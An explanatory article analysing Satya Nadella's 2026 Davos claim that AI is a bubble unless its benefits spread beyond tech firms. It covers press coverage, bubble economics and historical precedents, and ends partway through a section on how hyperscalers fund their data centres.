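# Satya Nadella's warning that AI is a bubble if its benefits stay in tech

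## What Nadella said at Davos and what he meant

On 20 January 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that artificial intelligence (AI) could avoid being a bubble only if its benefits spread well beyond technology firms. He added that he was confident they would. He was speaking with Larry Fink, the head of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, at the forum's yearly meeting of business and political leaders in the Swiss Alps. A bubble is, roughly, a period when assets sell for far more than their future income can justify. Here the assets are mostly shares in the companies that build and run AI.

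### The boom and Microsoft's place in it

Much of the money in the AI boom comes from hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run very large data centres and rent out computing. In November 2025, an interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast told Nadella that these firms were heading for $500 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here chiefly data centres and their chips) the following year, and that no earlier technological revolution had matched this pace. Fears of a bubble unsettled Wall Street for much of the second half of 2025, but Nadella had not often spoken about them, as Angelo (2026) points out in *Satya Nadella's biggest AI bubble warning yet*. Investors had some reason to worry about whether AI's customers were benefiting. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC, cited by Angelo, 56% of chief executives reported that their companies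 were getting nothing out of AI, and only 10% to 12% saw a benefit to revenue or costs.

Microsoft was exposed to a crash in several ways. Its cloud business, Azure, rents computing to AI developers and their customers. It sells AI assistants under the name Copilot. It also owns a large piece of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) put the stake at 27% of a company that investors valued at $500 billion, so it was worth about $135 billion on paper. Microsoft had paid $13 billion for it. OpenAI had also promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, far more than its revenues. A loss-making start-up was therefore both one of Microsoft's biggest investments and one of its biggest customers. The relationship became slightly less close in October 2025, when Microsoft gave up its exclusive claim on OpenAI's data-centre business, according to The Irish Times' *AI boom could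 falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026). When Fortune asked Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, whether AI was a bubble, he said it was not one in the long term, and that he would speak only for Microsoft about the short term.

Fink, who was questioning Nadella, also had a stake in AI. Semafor noted that week that BlackRock has aggressively backed AI data centres, and Nadella referred on stage to the investments their two firms were making around the world.

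### The exchange with Fink

Fink introduced the theme in his opening remarks to the forum, before his conversation with Nadella. According to Fortune (2026), he said that AI's early gains were going to "the owners of models, owners of data and owners of infrastructure", and asked what would happen to everyone else. Nadella began his first answer with a letter of Fink's that he had read the day before. In Digital Watch's full transcript of the session, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), he recalls one line as asking how models, data and infrastructure could "spread more evenly to create surplus everywhere". If he was thinking of Fink's line about owners, he changed its subject. Fink was talking about who owns AI and so collects the income from it, while Nadella was talking about who gets to use it. Both could be right, since a hospital can gain a great deal from a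 technology without ever owning a share in it, but the difference arises again whenever Nadella speaks of "benefits".

Tokens are the small units of text or data that AI models take in and produce, and suppliers price the use of AI by the token. Nadella treats tokens as a new commodity, comparable to electricity, which firms and countries have to turn into economic growth. Surplus is his word for the economic gain left after subtracting the cost of producing it, wherever that gain arises. He never defined the word on stage. Fink asked him, "Does surplus mean fewer workers?" but went straight on to another question, which Nadella answered instead.

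That other question was about diffusion, the spread of a technology to people, firms and countries that did not create it. "Diffusion is everything," Nadella said. He complained that people were still admiring AI in the abstract and said they would have to start using it to change outcomes in health, education, public services and business. Otherwise, he said, the industry would lose its "social permission", the public's willingness to let AI use scarce resources such as electricity. Fink objected that, according to a research report he had just read, AI use so far skewed heavily towards educated people and educated economies. Nadella replied that mobile phones and networks already reach most of the world, so AI models can too. He described a farmer in rural India who, in early 2023, used a chatbot in a local language to learn about farm subsidies and had it complete a form for him. One demonstration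 from three years earlier is thin evidence of worldwide diffusion, and Nadella went on to say that a country would first need capital, suitable policies and a modern electricity grid, among other things.

Fink then said that many people thought there might be a bubble. He said the spread of the technology mattered most to an investor because it transforms demand, and the companies or countries that spread it fastest would be "the ultimate winners, not the technology creator". In the reply that made the news, Nadella said that "for this not to be a bubble, by definition," the benefits had to be "much more evenly spread". It would be "a telltale sign" of a bubble, he said, "if all we're talking about are the tech firms", since such talk concerns only the supply side, the making of AI rather than its use.

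Nadella's example was a drug that reaches the market and succeeds because AI sped up its clinical trial. AI could help with the other work a new drug requires without finding the "magical molecule" itself. The gain would go to a drug company and its patients, and people would talk about the drug rather than the AI. Nadella did not name such a drug. He said only that "it's happening", and that this made him "much more confident" that AI would build on cloud computing and mobile networks, spread faster and "bend the productivity curve". Productivity is usually measured as output per hour worked, known as labour productivity.

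The last part of Nadella's answer got the least attention, but it contains much of his economic argument. He contrasted growth from "local surplus" with growth "driven by capital expenses", which he called "a narrow point in time calculation". When a company builds a data centre, the construction counts towards the country's output that year. The economy grows even if nobody finds a good use for the data centre, but that growth ends when construction does. Growth from surplus lasts as long as the users of AI do better with it than they did without it. Nadella then said that half of Microsoft's capital spending went outside the United States, so the company needed customers in many countries, and those customers would keep buying only if AI left them with a "local surplus". On this account, the money for the data centres must eventually come from the users' gains.

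Nadella stated a condition and did not forecast a crash. He said that avoiding a bubble "requires" the benefits of AI to be more evenly spread, so if they stay narrow, AI is a bubble. He did not claim that wide benefits would rule a bubble out, and that does not follow from the condition. He expected AI to meet the condition, but his words imply that it had not yet done so in January 2026. The benefits had to be more evenly spread than they were, and he granted that growth from capital spending was "what we're seeing in the developed world in particular".

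### How the press reported it

Most outlets reported Nadella's remarks as a warning. The Financial Times report in The Irish Times opens with the risk of a speculative bubble and doesn't mention his confidence until its fourth paragraph. The word "warns" appears in the titles of The Star's *Microsoft CEO warns AI needs to spread beyond Big Tech* (2026), PYMNTS's *Microsoft CEO Warns of Bubble if AI Doesn't Spread Beyond Big Tech* and TechSpot's *Satya Nadella warns AI must go mainstream to avoid becoming a bubble*. By contrast, *Microsoft CEO Nadella*, from the German technology site heise online, says in its first sentence that he "currently sees no speculative bubble" around AI.

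The reports contradict each other much less in their bodies than in their openings. The Financial Times and heise online both include Nadella's condition for a bubble and his confidence, though each changes his words slightly. He never said outright that there was no bubble, so heise online overstates his view. ITPro's *Satya Nadella says a 'telltale sign' of an AI bubble* is more accurate with "appears confident". The Financial Times describes the telltale sign as only tech groups *benefiting*, but Nadella had spoken of what people *talk about*. Talk is easy to observe but a poor measure of benefit, since newspapers could write only about chipmakers while hospitals were saving money.

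Two trade magazines made a plainer mistake. Business Chief's *Microsoft CEO at Davos* and AI Magazine's *WEF* (2026) both credit Nadella with Fink's line about "the ultimate winners, not the technology creator", and Business Chief adds that Nadella considered AI far too widespread to be a bubble. The speaker of the line describes what "we see as an investor", which fits the head of an asset manager but hardly the head of a software company. Digital Watch prints the line under Fink's name, and two transcripts of other broadcasts, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella at WEF Session Moderated by BlackRock's Larry Fink* (2026) and *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella interacts at World Economic Forum session in Davos* (2026), also attribute it to the questioner.

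None of the three transcripts is reliable word for word, because they were produced by software that misidentifies speakers. Digital Watch's version merges several of Fink's questions, including one about differences between countries, into Nadella's answers. It also attributes the remark "right now, that's what we're seeing more", about growth from capital spending, to Nadella, while one of the others attributes it to Fink. Where Nadella recalls meeting an executive, one transcript names the executive's company as Generali, the Italian insurer, and the other two name it as General Electric. The central sentences about the bubble are nearly the same in all three. For more doubtful passages, only the video is reliable.

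### The same idea before and after Davos

Nadella had been making this argument for at least a year. In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what would happen if Microsoft's AI revenue, then $13 billion a year, grew tenfold. Nadella answered that he would look first at growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. If AI was to be another Industrial Revolution, he said, growth should match. He mentioned rates of 10%, 7% and 5% before settling on "the world growing at 10%" as "the real benchmark". He dismissed a company's claim to have reached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He also put growth in rich countries at 2%, or zero after inflation, but the usual figure of around 2% already excludes inflation. Growth of 10% would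 be roughly three times the recent rate for the world economy.

Nadella told Patel that growth of this kind "can't just be supply-side" and that "the big winners here are not going to be tech companies" but the broader industries that use AI. Fink said something close to this at Davos, so the magazines that mixed up the two men did not attribute to Nadella a view he rejects.

Patel objected that 10% growth in a world economy of about $100 trillion would add $10 trillion a year, and asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion and not $800 billion. Nadella replied that supply and demand have to match at some point, and that he used the revenue from running models for customers as a check on how much to build. Patel then pointed out that railway builders did not wait for ticket sales, and Nadella remarked that there had been "a lot of money lost".

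Parts of the same interview seem to conflict with what Nadella said at Davos. He said that "there will be overbuild", and that he was thrilled to be leasing capacity in 2027 and 2028 because all the building would bring prices down. He evidently does not think a glut of data centres would mean AI had failed, although many investors would call such a glut a bursting bubble. When Patel asked where the value in AI would be created, the first winners Nadella named were the hyperscalers that do well, companies like his own. Presumably he means that technology firms can prosper as long as their customers do. He told Patel that once productivity and growth pick up, "we'll be fine as an industry".

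Three weeks before Davos, Nadella made much of the same argument in *Looking Ahead to 2026*, a post on his personal blog, sn scratchpad. He wrote that AI was entering "a phase of widespread diffusion" and that people were beginning to tell "spectacle" from "substance". He described a "model overhang", in which models can already do more than people know how to use, and argued that AI would need real-world results to have "societal permission". The post does not use the word "bubble". ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella wants an end to the term 'AI slop'* countered that return on investment was still a key hurdle for companies buying AI.

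In July 2026 Fareed Zakaria of CNN asked Nadella whether AI was in a bubble, and pointed out that OpenAI had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars while earning a fraction of that. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nadella did not dispute this. He called AI a general-purpose technology, one that most industries can use, as they use electricity. He said it would raise productivity, and that this productivity had to turn into "very broad-based economic growth". Without such growth, he said, "we're not going to have this movie end well".

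Nadella used a different standard each time. In February 2025 it was a growth rate, in January 2026 an even spread of benefits, and in July 2026 growth that is both broad and visible in GDP. AI could meet one of these standards without meeting the others. GDP could grow quickly while most of the new income went to a handful of firms, and patients or schoolchildren could benefit from cheap AI in ways that barely show up in GDP. Only the 10% figure is precise enough to show clearly that AI has missed it, and Nadella did not repeat it at Davos.

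Nadella has returned to this theme since Davos. In June 2026 he likened the arrival of AI to the early years of globalisation and cautioned that it could "hollow out entire industries" (Moore, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns AI dominance could 'hollow out entire industries'*). By September he was calling the AI industry "way too self-obsessed" at a time when ordinary people wanted to see benefits (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*).

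### The links in the argument

Put together, Nadella's statements form a chain of claims, and any one of them could turn out false while the rest hold.

1. If the benefits of AI stay within technology firms, AI is a bubble. Nadella treats this as true by definition, although the ordinary meaning of the word concerns prices and income and makes no mention of who benefits.
2. The hyperscalers and their backers can keep paying for data centres until demand from the rest of the economy catches up.
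3. Tokens keep getting cheaper, and the public goes on letting AI have the electricity it needs. At Davos Nadella put the fall in token prices at a half every three months.
4. Firms outside technology, and countries outside the rich world, take up AI in earnest. Nadella thinks this depends above all on how many people have the skills to use it.
5. Use of AI turns into higher productivity. He told Fink not to expect immediate results, because firms first have to do the "hard work" of changing how they operate.
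6. The users keep enough of the gain. A firm that cannot build its own know-how into a model it controls is, in Nadella's words, "leaking enterprise value" to a model company.

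## Whether narrow benefits would make AI a bubble

Economists identify a bubble by comparing an asset's price with its fundamental value, which is what its expected future income is worth today. That comparison doesn't depend on whether anyone but the owners gains, so under this definition Nadella is wrong that narrow benefits would make AI a bubble "by definition." There is a better argument close to his, but it needs some arithmetic first.

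### Price and fundamental value

The simplest formula for fundamental value is

P = D / (r − g)

- P is what the asset is worth today.
- D is the income it will bring its owners over the next year. For a company, this is the cash left after paying for wages, electricity, taxes and new equipment.
- r is the yearly return investors demand for holding the asset, given its risk.
- g is the rate at which the income grows each year, for ever.

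The formula gives the sum of what all future payments are worth today. Next year's payment, D, is worth D/(1 + r) today, because an investor who put that amount aside at a return of r would have D in a year. The following year's payment, which has grown by g, is worth D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² today, and so on. As long as r is greater than g, the terms shrink and the sum comes to P = D/(r − g). If the market price is far above P, there is a bubble.

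Small changes in g have a large effect on a company's value. If D is $1 billion, r is 9% and income will grow at 6% a year, r − g is 3% and the company is worth about $33 billion. If income will grow at 5%, r − g is 4% and the company is worth $25 billion, a quarter less, although next year's income is the same. Nobody can forecast an AI company's growth over several decades to within one percentage point, so two careful investors could easily disagree by a quarter about what it is worth, and by much more if they also disagree about r.

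The formula also assumes steady growth, which young companies don't have. Analysts usually forecast such a company's income year by year and apply the formula only to the period after growth has settled. That makes the estimate more realistic but no more certain, since most of the value often comes from income in distant years.

### Two invented cases

Suppose that AI brings the world $1,000 billion of benefit a year, and that hospitals, farms, schools and factories everywhere share in it. AI's suppliers compete so fiercely that they keep only 5% of the benefit as profit, a share economists call value capture. They earn $50 billion a year, so if r − g is 4%, their fundamental value is $1,250 billion. If investors pay $3,000 billion for them, or 2.4 times that value, AI is a bubble even though its benefits are widely spread.

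Now suppose that AI proves useful only to some banks and software companies, and that the total benefit is $100 billion a year. One or two suppliers dominate the market and keep 80% of that benefit, earning $80 billion a year. With r − g again at 4%, they are worth $2,000 billion. If the market price is $1,800 billion, their shares are slightly underpriced. Investors have not overpaid, even though the benefit is a tenth as large as before and most of it stays with technology firms.

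The case of the banks is a counterexample to Nadella's claim, but the case of the hospitals and farms isn't, since he never said that wide benefits were enough to rule out a bubble. It does weaken the reassurance that he and Fink both took from AI's spread. In Digital Watch's transcript, Fink assumes in his next question that demand from companies and governments "eliminates any fears" of a bubble. Demand alone can't do that, since investors can always pay too much for it.

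### The better argument

Nadella's complaint about the supply side is sound, because technology firms cannot go on selling to one another forever. Suppose a chipmaker sells $10 billion of chips to a cloud company. The cloud company rents them to an AI developer for $12 billion, and the developer pays with money that the chipmaker has invested in it. All three can report impressive activity. But together they have received nothing from anybody else, since one firm's revenue is another's cost or investment, and they have spent money on wages and electricity.

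New investment can fill the gap for years, but investors expect their money back. The income of the whole group eventually has to come from outside customers who gain enough to keep paying, which is presumably the "local surplus" Nadella had in mind. This claim about accounting and time is much more plausible than the claim about definitions.

It is also a weaker claim, because the industry needs outside customers but doesn't need them to be evenly spread. A few hundred banks, drug companies and advertisers in rich countries might be enough, and they need to gain only slightly more than they pay. The argument also doesn't specify how much profit from outside customers is enough. In the example above, $80 billion a year can justify valuing the suppliers at $2,000 billion, but not $3,000 billion. Even revenue from outside the industry doesn't prove lasting demand, since a customer may buy AI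 for a year or two because everyone else is buying it.

The argument is stronger if suppliers keep only a small share of the benefit. With r − g at 4%, a value of $3,000 billion requires profits of $120 billion a year. If suppliers keep 80% of the benefit, the total benefit has to be $150 billion a year, which a handful of industries could provide. If they keep 5%, it has to be $2,400 billion a year, more than 2% of world output. A gain of that size seems unlikely to stay within one industry. So Nadella's condition is roughly right if both share prices are high and suppliers keep little of the benefit.

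### How much innovators usually keep

In the best-known estimate of value capture, the American economist William Nordhaus calculated in 2004 that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total gain from their innovations. Nearly all the rest goes to buyers. The 2.2% figure covers American business outside farming over the whole postwar period, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Nordhaus estimated that innovators initially capture 7% of the gain, and combined this with an estimate of how quickly that share shrinks as competitors copy the innovation and prices fall.

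Nordhaus also applied the idea to the internet boom. He imagined a "new economy" making up 5% of output, where productivity growth jumped from 5% to 15% a year after 1995. This would at first add about $75 billion a year to society's gains. If the new companies could keep 90% of the gains, their value should rise by about $6 trillion, which is close to what the stock market actually added between 1995 and 2000. Investors had priced internet companies as if they would keep almost all the gains they created. If the companies kept 2.2%, the rise should have been about $150 billion, by simple proportion.

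Multiplying the benefits of AI by 2.2% would not give Microsoft's value. Nordhaus estimated only the extra profit from innovation, above the normal return on invested money, and a company that builds data centres may earn that normal return as well. His figure is also an average over very many innovations. A firm can do far better than average if it has a strong patent or locked-in customers, or worse if its market is crowded.

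Howard Marks, the co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree Capital, quotes Warren Buffett on the car industry in a memo to clients (Marks, 2025, *Is It a Bubble?*). Buffett thought the car was probably the most important invention of the first half of the 20th century, but only three of the 2,000 American companies that went into the business survived.

### Railways and optical fibre

The British railway mania of the 1840s is the example writers on AI cite most often. It lasted about five years. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who has studied the mania at length, calculates that the money spent, as a share of the economy, was equal to $4 trillion to $5 trillion in the United States when he was writing. At the peak in 1847, about twice as many men were building railways as were serving in the British Army. Almost all the money came from individual investors,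 among them Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters.

The railways had plenty of customers outside the railway industry, and Odlyzko thinks it is easy to argue that the mania benefited the British economy as a whole. It still ended in one of the greatest financial crashes in history. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), he argues that investors could have seen this coming, because trustworthy figures available at the time suggested that demand was too low to produce the revenues and profits they expected. The railways were therefore a bubble despite their broad benefits, because demand was too small for the price, much as in the invented case of the hospitals and farms.

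The economist Tim Harford found that Odlyzko, as well as William Quinn and John Turner, who have written a history of bubbles, were less optimistic than many people about whether the railway bubble did good (*Are bubbles good, actually?*, 2025). The popular argument is that investors lost their money but Britain got its railways. One reason for doubt is that both contemporaries and modern observers have thought the network inefficient. Odlyzko (2016) adds that central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced an even worse one, because the planners would have shared the mistaken ideas of the time.

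The telecoms boom of the late 1990s fits Nadella's argument much better, because the industry was selling to itself in expectation of customers who had not yet arrived. Companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed. Marks explains that two companies that each own fibre have only an asset on their books, but if each buys capacity from the other, both can report a profit, and many did. Equipment makers also lent network operators the money to buy their equipment before the operators had enough customers to justify it. As late as May 2000, an executive of WorldCom, one of the largest operators, was still saying in talks that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, which would be growth of about twelvefold a year.

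The customers did eventually arrive. Marks quotes the journalist Derek Thompson, who calls the broadband build-out a bubble that transformed America. Marks also discusses the economist Carlota Perez, who thinks this order of events is normal. In her account, speculators pay for a new technology's infrastructure, often unwisely. After the bubble bursts, the technology spreads through the economy using what they built. If AI follows the same course, its benefits could spread widely after a crash. In Perez's account, a bubble helps pay for the diffusion that Nadella described as the way to avoid one.

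### Recognising a bubble in advance

An enormous speculative boom does not always end badly for investors. Britain's railway mania of the 1830s was wildly speculative, with real investment comparable, as a share of GDP, to about $2 trillion in the United States in 2010, yet investors made money from it (Odlyzko, 2010, *This time is different*). Anyone who had called it a bubble because of the excitement would have been wrong. The memory of its success probably made the railway mania of the 1840s worse.

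Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for his work on asset prices, doubts that anyone can identify bubbles. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Prices often fall after a large rise, but calling the rise a bubble is only hindsight if nobody could have predicted the fall.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, looked for every case since 1928 in which an American industry's shares had risen by more than 100% in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market, and found 40. On average, these shares did about as well as the rest of the market over the next two years, so Fama was right that a steep rise does not predict poor returns. For example, health-sector shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for another three years.

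Large price run-ups did predict a higher chance of a crash, which Greenwood and colleagues defined as a fall of at least 40% within two years. The chance was 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50%, 53% for those that had beaten it by 100%, and 80% for those that had beaten it by 150%. It is difficult to make money from this pattern because prices often keep rising first. In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices peaked on average six months after the industry first met the test, and they rose by another 30% in the meantime.

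Booms were more likely to crash when prices had become more volatile, companies had issued more new shares, the rise had been more abrupt, and newer firms had risen more than older ones. In the American data, sales growth did not help to identify the booms that crashed, though it helped somewhat in other countries. This matters for AI because its defenders often cite fast-growing revenue as proof that the boom is sound.

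Forty cases is a small sample, and some of them overlap. The dot-com boom accounts for four, since software, computer hardware, electronic equipment and measuring equipment count as separate industries. Greenwood and colleagues adjusted their statistics for this and found a similar pattern in foreign markets. Their results can support the claim that a crash is more likely than not, but not a definite claim that an industry is or is not in a bubble.

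### A crash without a mistake

Share prices could also soar and collapse without anyone being irrational, according to the theory in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009). The theory starts with a new technology whose effect on productivity is unknown. A few small companies try it, and investors learn from the results. The rest of the economy adopts it only if the expected gain is large enough to cover the cost of switching and the risk of being wrong.

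At first the risk is confined to the small companies. An investor who owns a little of everything will hardly notice if they fail, and so demands little extra return for holding them. If the results are good, the whole economy becomes more likely to adopt the technology. A later disappointment would hurt everyone's wealth at once. Investors can't escape that risk by owning a little of everything, so they demand a higher return.

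In the formula, good news about the technology raises D and g, which pushes P up, but it also raises r, which pushes P down. Suppose D is $1 billion, g is 5% and r is 9%, so that the company is worth $25 billion. Good news then raises D to $1.2 billion, but it also makes adoption so likely that r rises to 11%. The company's value falls by a fifth, to $20 billion.

Pástor and Veronesi calculate that the rise in income matters more early on and the rise in r matters more later, so prices go up and then down. Investors in their model never expect the fall, because they don't know whether the economy will adopt the technology. The pattern looks more predictable in hindsight than it was, because historians choose to study the technologies that succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi find the expected signs in two periods. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq, the exchange where most internet companies listed,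 became twice as sensitive to movements in the whole market. In the United States, railway shares fell further than other shares in the years up to 1857, at about the time it became clear that railways would cross the country.

If this theory applied to AI, it would count against Nadella's warning, since the shares of AI companies would fall *because* AI was spreading to the rest of the economy. It probably doesn't apply. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its original code. They found that share prices crash only in a simplified version, in which the whole economy decides whether to adopt the technology on a single date fixed in advance. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected decision from not adopting to adopting, and r jumps. When companies can adopt the technology whenever they choose,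 r rises gradually and share prices rise throughout. Pástor and Veronesi had written that the two versions behave similarly, but for the second, more realistic version they reported only the ratio of share prices to the book value of companies' assets, which can fall while prices rise.

Gutierrez and Ready also examined profits. If the theory is right, share prices should start to fall while profits are still improving. But when internet shares collapsed, the companies' profitability was falling steeply too, so investors had an ordinary reason to sell. For AI companies, prices and profitability rose together between October 2022 and December 2025. Nobody can measure how likely investors thought economy-wide adoption was at each moment, so this last comparison is only suggestive. Still, the case against the theory is stronger than the case for it, so the theory is a weak basis for explaining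 a future crash in AI shares as a by-product of success.

### Other tests of an AI bubble

Nadella's telltale sign of a bubble, that people talk only about technology firms, was one of several tests proposed at the time. The day after his session, Fink interviewed Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) are the main chips used for AI. In Digital Watch's *Conversation with Jensen Huang, President and CEO of NVIDIA*, Huang said "one good test on the AI bubble" was to try to rent an Nvidia GPU. GPUs were very hard to find, he said, and rental prices were rising even for chips two generations old.

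Anyone can check this test from week to week. A glut of computing would probably show up in rental prices early, and rising rents on old chips are some evidence against the fear that chips become worthless within a few years. But a high rent today is evidence about D, while most of the disagreement over AI's value concerns g. It also matters who is renting. Huang attributed the demand to the number of new AI companies, which had received most of the more than $100 billion that venture capitalists invested in 2025, and to established firms, such as the drug maker Eli Lilly, moving their research budgets towards AI. Nadella's argument requires outside customers like Lilly. A start-up that rents chips with its investors' money doesn't qualify, at least until it has customers of its own. Both pay the same rental price, so the price doesn't show which kind of customer is renting. Fink, not Huang,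 concluded that "we're far from an AI bubble".

In his December 2025 memo, Marks starts with the economist's comparison between price and value, but finds it hard to apply because nobody knows what AI will be able to do, who will profit from it or when. One of his examples is Etched, a start-up founded by college dropouts to compete with Nvidia. Etched raised $120 million in 2024. If it had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth $1 trillion, that chance alone was worth $1 billion, more than eight times the money invested. Marks calls this "lottery-ticket thinking". He says the arithmetic is sound, but a large enough prize will justify almost any price.

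Marks therefore looks mostly at how investors behave. The signs of excess he lists include first funding rounds of $1 billion for new companies. Thinking Machines, founded by a former OpenAI executive, raised $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation without having released a product. But AI already had around a billion users, and the largest AI companies had lower share prices relative to their profits than Microsoft, Cisco and Oracle had in the dot-com years. Marks gives no verdict, writing that "bubbles are best identified in retrospect" and that if the enthusiasm for AI does not end in a bubble, "that will be a first". It is hard to see what evidence could prove him wrong. Still, his advice to invest a moderate amount fits what Greenwood and colleagues found about the odds.

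Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already acknowledged that there was a bubble (Paoli, 2025). In a conversation with John Elkann, the chairman of Ferrari, in Turin on 3 October 2025 (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), Bezos called AI "a kind of industrial bubble". He said that such bubbles are "not nearly as bad" as financial ones, because society keeps the inventions after the investors have lost their money (The Hill). Marks discusses a similar distinction, from the writers Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, between bubbles that leave a new technology behind and bubbles that leave nothing. He accepts it but points out that both kinds destroy investors' wealth.

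Bezos was describing what a bubble leaves behind, so his distinction can't settle whether there is one. But his example exposes a weakness in Nadella's telltale sign, because it suggests that a bubble can still benefit the public. Bezos said that investors in the biotechnology industry of the 1990s "all lost money" while the public gained several life-saving drugs. At Davos, Nadella offered a successful new drug as a reason to think AI was not a bubble.

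## How the AI build-out is paid for and how it could fail

Nadella's interviewer expected the hyperscalers to spend $500 billion in 2026, but by late October Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner) and Meta (Facebook's owner) planned to spend a combined total of about $730 billion that year. Nadella's argument depends on this spending continuing until the rest of the economy gains enough from AI to pay for it. In the autumn of 2026, many investors began to doubt that this would happen.

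### From investors to data centres and back

Suppose an insurance company pays Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for help with processing claims. Anthropic spends much of that money on computing, which it rents from the hyperscalers Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies spend it on electricity, buildings and chips, many of them from Nvidia, and Nvidia pays the factories that make its chips. If the insurer and other customers paid enough, their money could fund the whole chain. In 2026 they paid far too little to cover the cost of building, so investors made up the difference. Some bought shares in the AI laboratories. Others owned shares in the hyperscalers and let them spend money on data centres instead of paying it out as dividends.

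Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after paying for buildings and equipment. When it is negative, the company has to use its savings, borrow or sell new shares.

| Company | Capital expenditure, July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026 | Free cash flow | Growth of cloud revenue over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | about $220 billion | −$42.4 billion (12 months) | 39% |
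| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | about $200 billion | −$9.1 billion (quarter) | more than 100% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion | positive, by its own forecast for the year to June 2027 | 48% (Azure) |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion (quarter) | none reported |

Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash in the twelve months to September, 29% more than in the year before. It still ended up $42.4 billion short, mainly because of its investments in AI, according to its third-quarter results (Amazon, 2026). Its $220 billion spending plan is up from $128 billion in 2025 and includes some spending on robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027, according to a report on its call with analysts, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026).

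Alphabet raised $84.8 billion in June by selling equity, $10 billion of it to Berkshire Hathaway. One analyst quoted in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) described the company as "funding the AI buildout with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". Meta planned to create a new class of shares and to move money out of its loss-making virtual-reality business. Only Microsoft still expected to pay for its data centres out of what it earns.

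Melissa Otto of S&P Global puts capital expenditure across the technology industry at $404 billion in 2025 and $790 billion in 2026, and expects it to keep rising to $1.2 trillion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

### What the data centres have to earn

In the same quarter, Amazon reported the highest operating margin in its history. A company can be very profitable and short of cash at the same time because of depreciation, which spreads the cost of a data centre over the years the building and its equipment are expected to last. During a building boom, a company spends cash quickly, but most of the cost reduces its reported profit in later years.

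Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres, $60 billion of it on chips that last five years and $40 billion on buildings that last twenty. Depreciation is $12 billion a year on the chips and $2 billion on the buildings, or $14 billion in all. Investors also want a return on their money, which at 9% is $9 billion in the first year. The data centres therefore have to bring in $23 billion that year, plus enough to cover electricity and staff. In the second year, the 9% applies only to the $86 billion left after depreciation, so the return falls to about $7.7 billion.

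If the chips last only three years, their depreciation rises to $20 billion a year and the first-year total to $31 billion. The company has spent the same money on the same equipment but needs a third more income. Even a working chip becomes worthless once newer chips do the same work with so much less electricity that nobody will rent the old one. According to Jensen Huang, rents on old Nvidia chips were rising in January 2026, so they evidently still had customers.

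Microsoft's spending is more sensitive to how long chips last than the spending in the example. About three quarters of its capital expenditure in the quarter went on short-lived assets such as memory chips, according to the Chinese financial site 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). If chips make up $75 billion of every $100 billion spent, the first-year total is about $25 billion if they last five years and about $35 billion if they last three.

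The example also gives a rough idea of what the whole boom requires. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, the three that rent out computing on a large scale, planned to spend $590 billion in 2026. With the original mix of chips and buildings, that spending would need to bring in about $136 billion a year if the chips last five years and $183 billion if they last three. The three companies' cloud businesses took in about $110 billion in the third quarter of 2026, at least $39 billion more than a year earlier. Over a full year, that increase would be about $156 billion. This would cover the cost of the equipment if the chips last five years, with little left for electricity and staff, but not if they last three.

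This comparison is crude. The growth in revenue came partly from data centres that opened before 2026, while much of the equipment bought in 2026 was not yet earning anything. Some of that equipment will run the companies' own products, such as Google's search engine, and will never produce cloud revenue. The existing cloud businesses were also making good profits. Amazon's earned $17.8 billion on sales of $46 billion, and Google's profit margin was 36%. So the build-out in 2026 was not plainly a waste of money, but it depended on cloud revenue continuing to grow very fast. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

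### Who has promised to pay

The hyperscalers have signed contracts for services they have not yet delivered. Microsoft's backlog of these orders from business customers reached $677 billion at the end of September 2026, 73% more than a year earlier, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. Amazon's cloud backlog was $578 billion. At its current rate of cloud sales, Microsoft would take about two and a half years to deliver its backlog, even if it sold its cloud services to nobody else.

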